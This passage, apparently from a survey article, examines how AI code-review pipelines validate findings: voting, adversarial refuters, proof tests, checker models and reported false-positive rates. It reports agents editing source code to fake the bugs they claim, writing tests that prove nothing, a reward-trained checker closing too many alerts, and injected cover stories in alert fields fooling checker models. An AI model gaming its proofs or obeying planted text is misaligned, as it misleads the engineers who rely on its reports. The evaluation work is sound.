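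The contrast is probably smaller than it appears, because a matched finding only had to name the right type of vulnerability to count as repeated, while an unmatched one had to name the same type, file and line each time. The bugs were also fairly easy to find. In *HoF-Bench*, where they were harder, requiring all four passes to agree would have discarded 62% of the models' successful finds.

Some false findings appear in every run. In one of the JavaScript projects, a function builds a database command from user input and passes it to a helper called dbQuery. The helper only prints the command and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. All 25 Claude runs still reported an injection vulnerability there. All 25 also reported the probably real one that Snyk's scanner had missed. Counting votes can't distinguish the two cases, but reading the helper function is enough to show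 that the first is false.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), an account of one person's month-long search for defects with teams of agents, describes a more elaborate false finding. Ten agents reviewed a suspected flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and all ten confirmed it. The supposed flaw let an attacker learn about a secret key by sending altered messages and checking whether the software treated the padding as valid. All ten reviews relied on the wrong assumption that valid padding meant the software had recovered the real key. For an altered message, the software recovers a wrong key, which then fails a later check in the same way as invalid padding does. Another agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and the responses that would have differed if the flaw were real were identical.

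Agents can also unanimously reject a real bug. In lcms2, an image-colour library, they dismissed an overflow because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. After Agarwal intervened, an agent with a different assignment found a 4.8 KB file that would trigger it, and the bug received an official vulnerability number. Agarwal concludes that unanimity alone shouldn't raise confidence. A few memorable failures aren't enough to support that conclusion, because Agarwal doesn't report how often unanimous agents were right.

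Agreement is sometimes quite reliable. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (October 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether review reports had identified a known vulnerability. The two models agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports, and both were right in all 25 agreements that the researchers checked by hand. With a sample of only 25, the error rate could still be as high as about 11%. The task was also easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code has a bug, because the judges had a specific vulnerability to look for.

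Repaired code is a hard case for voting. *MultiVer* (2026), a vulnerability detector with several agents, flagged 86 of 102 repaired samples (84%) in its main setting. Weighted voting cut this to 35%, but the system then caught only 38% of the vulnerable samples. It was therefore almost as likely to flag repaired code as vulnerable code, so the vote had mostly reduced flags on both.

A vote also makes sense only among reviewers with the same task. *After the Party* (2026) compared three security scanners, only one of them a language model, on 61,990 add-ons for AI agents. Of these, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three. Requiring unanimity would have discarded 98% of the flagged add-ons, largely because the scanners inspected different features. Similarly, if a security reviewer doesn't flag a database query, that is no evidence that the query is fast.

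### Why a union can gain when a vote doesn't

Six models together caught clearly more of the errors planted in papers than the best single model did, which may seem odd if models make such similar errors.

Combining all the reviewers' findings in a union helps when reviewers find different faults, because only one of them has to report a fault for it to be included. A vote removes false findings only when reviewers make different mistakes. For example, one model might trace the length of a message through a file while another traces the login check, so they find different bugs. Both may still wrongly treat any command built from user input as one that reaches a database. Both will then report a harmless helper function that builds such a command, and a vote will not remove the false finding.

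Voting also loses much of the benefit of combining every reviewer's findings. On the production codebase that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, any rule requiring two models to agree would have discarded the 14% of vulnerabilities that only one model found.

The first half of this explanation is well supported, since several tests on code and papers show that different models find different errors. The second half is less certain for code review, because most studies of shared errors used tasks with a few permitted answers, where two models that are both wrong will often give the same one. A code reviewer can be wrong in thousands of places, so false findings may overlap less, and the many one-off findings in the JavaScript scans suggest this. But GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, from three different companies, all reported a bug in the repaired FreeBSD function every time. This was only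 one function, and it was chosen because it was likely to fool them.

None of these studies measures how often different models make the same false finding on ordinary code, because someone would have to check every model's unmatched findings and count the overlap. Until then, it is safer to use agreement to rank findings, as in Wu's ranking of comments on papers, than to decide which to delete. Ranking saves reading time and keeps faults that only one reviewer caught, provided that someone eventually checks the bottom of the list.

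## How the orchestrator checks a finding

Counting votes takes little compute, but it can't catch a mistake that every reviewer makes. Most pipelines therefore also check each finding separately before anyone acts on it. The value of a check depends on the share of real findings it keeps and the share of false findings it rejects.

### What a check does to the numbers

In the example of 1,000 functions, four passes flag about 9.4 of the 10 faulty functions and about 114 clean ones. If a check keeps 90% of the real findings and rejects 95% of the false ones, about 8.4 real findings and 5.7 false ones remain, so precision rises from 8% to 60%. Requiring two of four independent reviewers to agree gave similar precision but kept only 6.9 of the 10 faulty functions.

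| Real findings kept | False findings rejected | Real findings left | False findings left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 9.4 | about 114 | 8% |
| 90% | 95% | 8.4 | 5.7 | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 9.3 | 5.7 | 62% |
| 70% | 95% | 6.6 | 5.7 | 54% |
| 90% | 99% | 8.4 | 1.1 | 88% |
| 90% | 80% | 8.4 | 22.7 | 27% |
| 90% | 50% | 8.4 | 56.8 | 13% |

The check multiplies the ratio of real to false findings by

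share of real findings kept / share of false findings let through

which is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 in the example. Rejecting 99% of the false findings instead of 95% lets through only a fifth as many, so the ratio becomes five times better. Keeping 99% of the real findings instead of 90% improves the ratio by only a tenth.

Precision is therefore a poor measure of how many real findings a check loses. A check that keeps only 70% of them still reaches 54% precision, although it discards almost three of the 9.4 faults.

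A second check with the same rates as the first would leave 7.6 real findings and 0.3 false ones if the two checks make independent mistakes. Two sessions of the same model reading the same code probably make correlated mistakes, for the same reasons that make votes unreliable.

### A confidence score with a cut-off

The weakest way to validate findings is to ask a model how sure it is of each one and drop those that score below a threshold. Anthropic's code-review plugin with five parallel reviewers scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. On this scale, 50 means a real but minor issue, 75 means high confidence that the issue is real and important, and 100 means certainty. If the model uses only the named points on the scale, the default threshold drops findings that the model is highly confident are real and important.

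A score adds no evidence about the code. It helps only if real findings tend to score higher than false ones. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) points out that a check can be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the findings it scores at 80% are real, and still be uninformative. For example, if 8% of findings are real, a model that scores every finding at 8% is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate the real findings from the false ones.

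*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) studies models that sort security alerts. The small models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every training example had that number, so a cut-off on their confidence did nothing.

Scores are more useful for deciding which findings need a better check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* describes a rule that accepts findings scoring above one cut-off, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to a stronger check. This rule is the best policy in the paper's simplified model, which assumes calibrated scores.

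### Rereading the source

A second session can reread the code and check whether the finding is right. This helps most when the second session has information the first one lacked.

*Sifting the Noise* (2026) gives an example in which a value from a browser cookie might reach a database command. A model that saw only the test file reported an injection. An agent with tools worked out that the value could get through only if (7 × 18) + 106 was 200 or less. The sum is 232, so the value never reaches the database. In other cases, the agent opened configuration files that the first model didn't have.

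Comfy's *How we got four rival AI labs to fight* describes a reviewer built on the same idea. Comfy makes the image-generation program ComfyUI, and in mid-2026 one of its engineers set up four models from different companies to review proposed changes: GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. Each model gets only the changed lines and reviews them twice, once assuming that the code is broken and once looking for unusual inputs that would break it. A single judge, the latest Claude Opus model, reads the changed files in full and labels each finding as verified, already present before the change, or false.

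By then the system had reviewed about 110 changes. In one that two people had already approved, four of the eight reviews flagged the same fault in shared code that splits long lists into pages. A misspelled sort direction would silently reverse the list. But the engineer hasn't measured how often the judge is right, and notes that it may favour findings from the Claude reviewer.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of check in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. They scanned add-ons for AI agents, manually reviewed all 848 that the scanner flagged for code vulnerabilities, and found that 315 were vulnerable. They then tested whether an automatic filter could have replaced the manual review. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

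| Filter | Real vulnerabilities kept, of 315 | False alerts rejected, of 533 | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code that removes known harmless patterns | 314 | about 98 | 42% |
| Model reading the lines around the risky operation | 285 | about 343 | 60% |
| Model reading the whole function | 200 | about 432 | 67% |

Reading the whole function made the model stricter, so it rejected more false alerts but also more than a third of the real vulnerabilities. Extra context evidently doesn't always help a judge distinguish real vulnerabilities from false alerts. Li and colleagues concluded that no filter was good enough and labelled everything by hand.

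Even a good reading can show only that the finding is consistent with the code as the reader understands it. The ten agents that confirmed a non-existent flaw in OpenSSL had all read the code and misunderstood the same step.

### An agent told to disprove the finding

Jain and colleagues found that models asked to judge comments on code accepted nearly all of them, including most of the invalid ones. One remedy is to require the validator to look for a reason the finding is wrong.

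Agarwal's month-long search for defects used this method. In the first round, one agent argued that a suspected bug was real, while two others tried to refute it. The refuters received the claim without the argument for it, which might have persuaded them. A suspected bug advanced only if neither refuted it with evidence from the code. The next round used two advocates and three refuters, and then a model from another company criticised the remaining claims.

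These reviews rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, about 63% in the first round. The critic from the other company rejected about five that had survived the earlier rounds. The 79% doesn't measure accuracy without a count of the real bugs among the rejected candidates. At least one rejected candidate, the lcms2 overflow that Agarwal rescued, was a real bug.

An agent told to look for objections to a finding can discover a specific fact that refutes it, such as an earlier check that makes the dangerous input impossible. If the agent finds no objection, there may be none, or it may have missed one. An agent told to reject findings may also do so for weak reasons, which is the opposite risk to agreeing too easily.

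### Checks by ordinary code

A program can confirm that a cited file, function or line exists, and that a proposed patch is valid code. This check costs almost nothing and gives the same result each time, no matter how persuasively the finding is written. It catches invented references, but a finding can cite a real line and still be wrong about what that line does.

The orchestrator could check rejections the same way. Gemma 4 31B dismissed the FreeBSD bug in clearbluejar's run because of a length check that isn't in the code. Requiring the model to cite the line that makes the code safe, and confirming that the line contains the check, would probably have caught that mistake.

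*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) measured separately how fixed rules and a model affect the checking of findings. In September 2026, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 attacked two deliberately vulnerable web applications in 40 runs. Some runs used a model to compare each finding with the recorded evidence, some used fixed rules for accepting findings and changing their severity, and others used both or neither. Moutesidis registered the design and the main tests before starting.

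| Check | Real findings kept | False findings caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.2% | 1.7% |
| Fixed rules | 100% | 0% |
| Model | 98.9% | 17.5% |
| Both | 93.8% | 22.6% |

The rules caught no false findings, and the model did nearly all the filtering. The small losses in the first row came from simple text rules that were always on. With both kinds of check, the system kept 76 of 81 real findings but also more than three-quarters of the false ones. In the 1,000-function example, these rates would leave 8.8 real findings and about 88 false ones, raising precision only from 8% to 9%.

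A Claude Opus model decided which findings were real, and a planned human check had not yet happened. The rates may therefore change, but they are a reason not to assume that any given validation step rejects 95% of false findings.

### A test that fails on the original code

The strongest common check is a test that triggers the reported fault in the unmodified code. A crash is the simplest result, but a test can also show faults that don't cause a crash. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Firefox bug that made some calculations slow without changing the answer. The test timed two similar loops, which took 165 and 5 milliseconds.

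A successful test shows how the program behaves on a particular input, but not whether that behaviour is wrong. For example, developers classed two of the bugs reported by Zhao and colleagues as intended behaviour. The test also doesn't show that an attacker could supply the input in a real system.

The test also needs checking, because agents often write tests that prove nothing. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 96 real and 96 false bug reports from seven large projects, including Chromium, OpenSSL and SQLite. The agents had to write a test that demonstrated the bug or say they couldn't. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 rejected only 4 of the 96 false reports. Some tests were separate programs that imitated the software without running it, and others failed for an unrelated reason.

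Zhao and colleagues' system, AnyPoC, divides the work of checking a bug report among three agents. The first checks the facts in the report. In one case, it rejected a report about Rust after finding that the documentation had changed to allow the supposedly forbidden operation. The second agent writes and runs a test. The third, which hasn't seen the second's reasoning, writes down what result would prove the bug, then reruns the test in a fresh copy of the software and looks for that result. It also rejects tests that depend on unrealistic settings.

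| System and model | Real bugs with a valid test, of 96 | Real bugs with an invalid test | Real bugs rejected | False reports rejected, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 43 | 51 | 2 | 4 |
| AnyPoC, Opus 4.5 | 62 | 6 | 28 | 82 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 14 |
| AnyPoC, GPT-5.2-Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 92 |

This structure made the same models much better validators, at about twice the cost per report. Spending the extra money on a second run of Claude Code didn't have this effect. The two runs together produced valid tests for 56 real bugs, but at least one run produced a test for 188 of the 192 reports.

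Half of the false reports came from a pool that AnyPoC had already rejected, which biases the test in its favour. The other half were reports that people had submitted to the projects. AnyPoC still rejected 40 of these 48 with Opus and 47 with the OpenAI model, so that bias doesn't explain the result.

A cheaper test uses the reviewer's own proposed fix. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a filter that runs the original program and the corrected one on the same tests. If both pass and give the same outputs, the filter drops the objection, because the fix changed nothing that the tests can detect. The filter may therefore drop a valid objection when the bug appears only on an input that none of the tests include.

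Anthropic promises this kind of validation in ultrareview, its larger cloud review service, saying that every reported finding is "independently reproduced and verified". A review typically takes 5–10 minutes and costs $5–25. Anthropic gives no error rate for the reproduction step, which makes ultrareview hard to compare with AnyPoC.

### Cloudflare's vulnerability search

Cloudflare's vulnerability search, as the company described it in June 2026, combines most of these checks. Its reviewers report too much by design, because several small weaknesses can sometimes form one serious attack. Validation therefore has to remove a lot, including some false proofs.

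Some agents edited the source code to make their exploit work, then reported the bug they had created. Others wrote tests that were true by definition, such as one showing that a function for executing commands executes commands. Others built exploits that ran correctly but assumed a nonsensical attack scenario, such as an attacker gaining write access to a database they already had permission to write to.

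Cloudflare's rules address these failures. Each test has to run against an untouched copy of the code, so an agent can't create the bug it reports. The output format also puts the description of the attacker first, so the reviewer can't add it afterwards to justify a conclusion.

The validator can't file findings of its own, because Cloudflare expects a reviewer allowed to judge its own work to confirm everything it reports.

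Some tests need something the agent doesn't have, such as a particular operating system or a production configuration file. Reviewers and validators can add these to a shared wishlist, and the program repeats the task once a person supplies the missing item. One entry asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm an exploit. Agents wrote to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories, so obtaining the right environment seems to be a large part of the work of proving a bug.

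Of the 20,799 raw findings, about 12,057 passed validation, and 7,245 were left for engineering teams after the later stages. The roughly 8,700 that dropped out at validation include false findings, duplicates, plausible findings that needed a person to reproduce them, and findings that went to other teams. Cloudflare reports that the share rejected at validation fell from 40% to 11%. If the 11% applies to all the raw findings, the validator rejected only about 2,300.

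Cloudflare attributes the fall to the better background information reviewers now receive. This may well be right, but a validator that had become more lenient would also cause it. Checking a sample of accepted and rejected findings by hand would distinguish the two explanations.

The second system, which runs on a different model, merges duplicates and checks whether each bug is still in the latest version of the code. It also searches internal documents, tickets and configuration to find out how the service runs in production. It can then distinguish between bugs an attacker could exploit now, real bugs an attacker can't reach, and bugs assigned to the wrong component.

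The studies of shared errors give some reason to doubt Cloudflare's description of the change of model as an independent second opinion. The information about production probably matters more than the change of model, since rereading the source code wouldn't reveal that a service isn't connected to the internet.

In the last automatic step, the program gathers more evidence by running the test before and after applying the proposed patch. The test should fail the first time and pass the second. If it still fails, the program blocks the patch. A model can repair a security bug and break something else, so a person reviews every patch before it enters the codebase.

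### How strong the checker has to be

The strongest model available seems the natural choice for checking. Canale tested this in November 2026 on simulated attacks against a large company's computer systems. Detection software raised alerts, and a model either closed each one or passed it to a human analyst. An attack was missed if the model closed every alert about it.

Gemini 4, the stronger model, and the much cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3 when judging every alert. But of the 39 attacks the software had detected, Gemini 4 missed 12, almost a third, and Flash Lite missed 17.

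In the complete pipeline, a fixed rule sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts and let the model close any other alert only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached an analyst whatever the model decided. The table shows what happened to the other 25, including with a 4-billion-parameter model that Canale trained in different ways.

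| Checker | Attacks lost, of 25 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, one round of training on examples | 15 | 2.2 |
| Same model, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Small model, two rounds of training on examples | 0 | 10.2 |

Without a model, there were 17.8 false alarms a day. Flash Lite lost only one more attack than Gemini 4 but left almost twice as many false alarms. The small model could also avoid losing attacks, but this depended heavily on its training.

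Gemini 4's perfect score was partly due to luck and the design of the pipeline. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but in each case another alert about the same attack stayed open. On three new simulated periods, it lost four attacks. The quality of the input mattered more than the choice between the two Gemini models. In one period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with alerts from a simpler detector and 67% with alerts from a better one, at the same number of false alarms.

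Training can also reward a checker for rejecting too many findings. Canale's reinforcement learning gave the small model 1 point for closing a false alarm and deducted 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert for review earned nothing if it was false and half a point if it was real. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and reviewing it earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%.

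When Canale left some types of attack out of the training, six versions trained this way closed 43–86% of the alerts about those attacks, compared with 36% before reinforcement learning. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but couldn't test this. A reward for validating code findings could have the same effect, especially if most of the findings in training are false.

A strong model may also be harder to mislead. In another of Canale's tests, an attacker wrote text into fields that the checker would read and tried again after each failure. Excluding cases that the model closed without any such text, Flash Lite wrongly closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and the same share within four. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. A comment in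 source code could falsely reassure a validator in the same way.

Adding a checker can make the final result worse. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues had five inexpensive models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5, solve 100 programming problems. Each model wrote three programs per problem, then read them and picked one. Accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower than when the model answered once.

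The judging step mostly failed by returning no valid choice. GLM-5 had written at least one correct program for 88 of the problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, and in 27 of the other 33 it had made no valid choice. Yang and colleagues then tried different ways of choosing from the same programs. At least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 combinations of model and problem.

| How the program is chosen | Correct, of 500 | Change from answering once |
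|---|---|---|
| Same model judges | 376 | −8.6 points |
| Same model judges, and the first program is used if it makes no choice | 437 | +3.6 points |
| The program that passes the most public examples is used | 453 | +6.8 points |

Running the examples gave the best result and cost 12–49% less than using the judge. Choosing a program is different from validating a finding, but two lessons probably carry over. A checker's failure to answer shouldn't count as a rejection, and where a cheap test exists, it is worth trying before paying for a model call. Comfy's system has a rule like the first. If a finding's severity is missing or garbled, the program labels the finding "medium" instead of dropping it.

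The checker therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the reviewer if it can run the code or see relevant information the reviewer lacked. If it can only read the same material again, a stronger model should help. However, Gemini 4's losses in the first test suggest that a stronger model's verdict on serious findings shouldn't be final.

### The real errors that a check rejects

AnyPoC rejected 28 of the 96 real bugs with one model and 33 with the other. It rejected 9 and 12 of the 48 bugs that a language model had reported, and 19 and 21 of the 48 that people had reported. The model-reported bugs came from the researchers' own search, which used AnyPoC to confirm bugs, so probably few of them are difficult to demonstrate. The rejection rate for an ordinary collection of real bugs may be closer to the rate for the human-reported ones, which is around 40%.

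Rules about evidence can cause such losses. One of Moutesidis's agents really took over another user's account, but the software had masked the part of the record that identified the user. The validator had to quote that part to accept the finding, so it rejected the finding. Strict proof requirements are likely to exclude real faults most often when the faults depend on timing, unusual hardware or a long series of events, because a short test in an isolated environment may never trigger them.

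Correct findings can also be lost for reasons unrelated to how convincing they are. Comfy's judge posts at most ten findings, and the company's engineer acknowledges that if a change has 14 real problems, four will not be posted. In *HoF-Bench*, additional rounds of review removed some correct findings along with the incorrect ones.

Most developers never measure these losses. An engineer notices a false finding after wasting time on it, but a real finding that the orchestrator rejects goes unnoticed unless the bug later causes trouble or another review finds it. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that most research tests how well models find vulnerabilities on their own, and few studies have measured how well they verify other scanners' output. Agarwal didn't measure recall either.

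One way to measure the losses is to examine a random sample of rejected findings. Li and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 findings rejected by the code that removed known harmless patterns, and none was a real vulnerability. With a sample of that size, up to 5.8% of the rejected findings could still be real.

The check can stay within that limit and still reject a large share of the real faults. In the 1,000-function example, it rejects about 108 false findings and one real one. Less than 1% of the rejected findings are real, even though the check loses 10% of the real findings it receives. A sample of 50 rejected findings would miss the real one more often than not. If 5.8% of the rejected findings were real, the check would have rejected about six real faults, more than half of those in the code.

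Testing the check on findings already known to be real is a more efficient way to measure how many real findings it rejects. If it keeps all 50 findings in such a test, it probably rejects fewer than 6% of real findings, however many false findings it normally receives. Li and colleagues also ran this test on 104 confirmed vulnerabilities, and their filter kept 103. The known findings should include some that are hard to prove, because a check that keeps every obvious crash may still reject subtler faults.

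## How many false findings get through

People use "false positive rate" for several different measures of a review pipeline. The same pipeline can look excellent on one and poor on another, so it matters which one a company or paper has measured.

### Four measures of the same pipeline

In the 1,000-function example, four passes flag about 123 functions. A check that keeps 90% of the real findings and rejects 95% of the false ones leaves about 8.4 real findings and 5.7 false ones. Suppose engineers mark one in ten of those false findings as wrong and say nothing about the others.

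| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings the pipeline rejects | 109 of 123 | 89% |
| Share that users mark as wrong | 0.6 of 14.1 | 4% |
| Share that an outside check finds false | 5.7 of 14.1 | 40% |
| Findings to read per real error | 14.1 / 8.4 | 1.7 |

Statisticians use "false positive rate" to mean the share of clean functions that the pipeline wrongly flags, which here is 5.7 of 990, or 0.6%.

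The share of findings that the pipeline rejects doesn't measure how many false ones get through. It can be high because the reviewers are careless, validation is strict or many findings are duplicates. For example, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH on six open-source projects and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. Fewer than one finding in 20 became a report, but that doesn't show how many of the 99 were false. The share that Cloudflare's validator rejects has the same limitation.

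The share of findings that users mark as wrong depends on how often they respond. An outside check is better evidence, but its result depends on what the checkers count as an error. If they judge a share *s* of the findings false, a reader has to go through an average of 1 / (1 − *s*) findings for each real error. Benchmarks such as *HoF-Bench* often report a higher share of false findings because their answer keys list only some of the real errors, so a correct finding that isn't listed counts as false.

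### Twenty-four configurations on one codebase

Galea Curmi and Wilde applied one outside check to 24 combinations of a model and an agent program, each of which scanned their production codebase twice. Each model first rechecked its own findings in a separate session and dropped those it no longer believed. A model from a different family then compared each new finding with the source code, and the finding counted as confirmed only if a test could demonstrate it. They define the false-report rate as

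(*F* + *U* + *B*) / (*T* + *F* + *U* + *B*)

where *T* is the number of confirmed findings, *F* the number rejected, *U* the number unresolved and *B* the number for which something blocked the proof. Counting unresolved and unproven findings as false makes the rate a pessimistic one. But it leaves out everything the model dropped when it rechecked itself, so a model can lower its rate by dropping more.

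For security findings, the rate ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%. The table shows eight of the configurations. Its last column covers all the real bugs a model found, including ordinary ones, and gives the share the model kept when it rechecked its findings.

| Model | Confirmed security findings per run | False-report rate | Real bugs kept after self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50.0 | 5.5% | 77% |
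| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% | 98% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 96.0 | 8.8% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.0 | 30.1% | 79% |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | not audited |

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest rate of false findings, probably in part because it discarded almost a quarter of the real bugs it had found. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as precise, but it discarded only 2% and confirmed nearly twice as many vulnerabilities. Qwen 3.8, a small model with 27 billion parameters, had a lower rate of false findings than Claude Opus 5.

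To find out how many true findings self-checking discards, Galea Curmi and Wilde rechecked the findings that 12 of the configurations had dropped. The models were wrong more often than right when they rejected their own findings. Of the 1,232 reports they had explicitly rejected, 680 were true, 541 were false and 11 were uncertain.

The actual loss was smaller, because many of the 680 repeated a bug the model had reported elsewhere in the same run. After merging duplicates, self-checking lost 455 real bugs and kept 3,979, a loss of about 10%. (These totals count a bug once for every run that found it.) The false-report rates imply that roughly 700 false findings survived in the same runs, so self-checking probably removed fewer than half of the false findings. A check with those rates would multiply the ratio of real to false findings by less than two, compared with 18 for the check in the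 worked example.

A model with a low false-report rate can still miss many vulnerabilities. Even GLM-5.3, the most productive configuration, found only 160 (60.4%) of the 265 vulnerabilities found across all configurations, and 38 (14.3%) were found by only one model.

A model's false-report rate for one kind of finding also can't be assumed for another. Gemma 4 31B had a false-report rate of 20.8% on security findings and 63.3% on ordinary bugs, although it confirmed so few ordinary bugs that the second figure is very rough. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher rate on security findings (12.0%) than on ordinary bugs (4.7%).

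The study covers one codebase, and the models ran in different agent programs, so small differences between their results mean little. The code's maintainers might also have judged differently, because they may accept the risk of some vulnerabilities or already block them in a part of the system that the models couldn't see. Galea Curmi and Wilde say that, judging by maintainers' feedback, the models usually overstated severity.

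### Findings that engineers mark as incorrect

Anthropic reported a much lower figure in March 2026, saying that its own engineers mark less than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. This figure counts only the errors that engineers reported. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings there were, how engineers mark them or how many received any response.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 findings are false and engineers mark one in twenty of those as false. They would mark seven or eight, or under 1% of all findings, although 15% are false. They would mark about the same share if only eight findings were false and they marked every one.

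An engineer has several reasons not to mark a false finding as wrong. Ignoring it takes no time, while marking it takes some confidence that it is wrong. Sometimes making the suggested change is quickest, because adding an unnecessary check can take a minute and proving that it's unnecessary can take an hour. The change then looks like agreement with the finding. An engineer who believes a false finding won't mark it either.

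The figure is still some evidence of accuracy, because engineers would probably complain more if Code Review posted a lot of obvious nonsense. The system also tries to verify bugs before it posts them. Anthropic reports that the share of changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this measures how often the system comments, not how often it is right. Having people check a random sample of the unmarked findings would settle the question with fairly little work.

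### Votes on comments about papers

Users didn't vote on most comments from the public version of OpenAIReview, and missing votes can greatly distort an error rate based on user feedback. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports on thirteen weeks in which anyone could upload a paper, have Claude Opus 4.6 review it, and vote on the comments. The system completed 1,360 reviews and showed users 27,587 comments. Users voted on 690 of these (2.5%), 407 up and 283 down.

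A language model then sorted the 283 downvoted comments by the likely reason for the vote, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

| Likely reason for the downvote | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The comment was false | 109 | 38.5% |
| It was correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| It was a trivial complaint | 49 | 17.3% |
| It asked for an unreasonable amount of detail | 43 | 15.2% |
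| The system had misread the file | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

Anthropic divides the number of comments that users marked as false by the number of all comments, which gives 0.4% (109 of 27,587). Among the comments that someone voted on, the share is 16%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many comments were false, because users who vote have probably seen an unusually useful or annoying comment, and they may vote for a false comment because it sounds right. By comparison, *To Err Is Human* reports a check of every finding about 60 AI papers, in which 17% of the findings were false.

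Even for comments that received votes, the votes don't reliably show which were false, since most of the downvoted comments weren't false. Some were correct criticism that the author didn't want.

Users could also click a button to mark a comment as resolved, and did so for 4.9% of comments. They resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down but only 24% of those they had voted up. The researchers conclude that people use the button to dismiss comments they disagree with, as well as to mark problems fixed. A company that counts resolved comments as accepted could easily be including dismissed ones.

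### When people check the vulnerabilities

The largest human check covers vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models found in open-source software. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that the company had shown its successes without saying how often the model wrongly flagged code. Without that rate, they argued, nobody could tell whether the examples were representative.

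Anthropic and its partners use the model to look for vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% of the findings as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so someone looking for serious vulnerabilities would have had to read about 1.6 findings to find each one.

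By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates and the firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that the firms confirmed 6,009 of those they reviewed, or 94.2%, which implies that the other 5.8% were false. The firms reproduce each issue before they confirm it, so this is far better evidence than a count of complaints.

That rate could be higher or lower among the other 31,590 candidates, because the process gives priority to critical and high-severity findings and the firms didn't review a random sample. The rate also doesn't cover most of the findings that maintainers have received. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them, it sent 3,225 without the outside check, some because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

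The definition of a true positive is also generous. It includes any real bug, even one that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because an attacker normally couldn't reach the code. Anthropic says it uses this definition because it relies on the firms' verdicts and learns only later what the maintainers think.

The security company VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, doubts the 94.2% figure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the rate rose while findings marked as duplicates went from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, and that Anthropic's ledger listed only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), published by a German technology site, compares this critique with Anthropic's data and finds it partly correct and partly based on a misreading.

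VulnCheck's argument about duplicates seems to be one of its weaker ones. It takes duplicates to mean that other people had found the bugs first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that a finding was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. A duplicate can still be a real bug, so the number of duplicates and the true positive rate can rise together. The dashboard counts 629 patches, about one for every eight findings reported. This small number is also weak evidence that findings are false, because patches take time and most candidates haven't reached a maintainer yet.

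Duplicates still make work for whoever receives them. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many findings it had reported were duplicates of each other.

VulnCheck's point about severity is stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

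### Forty-five reports to curl

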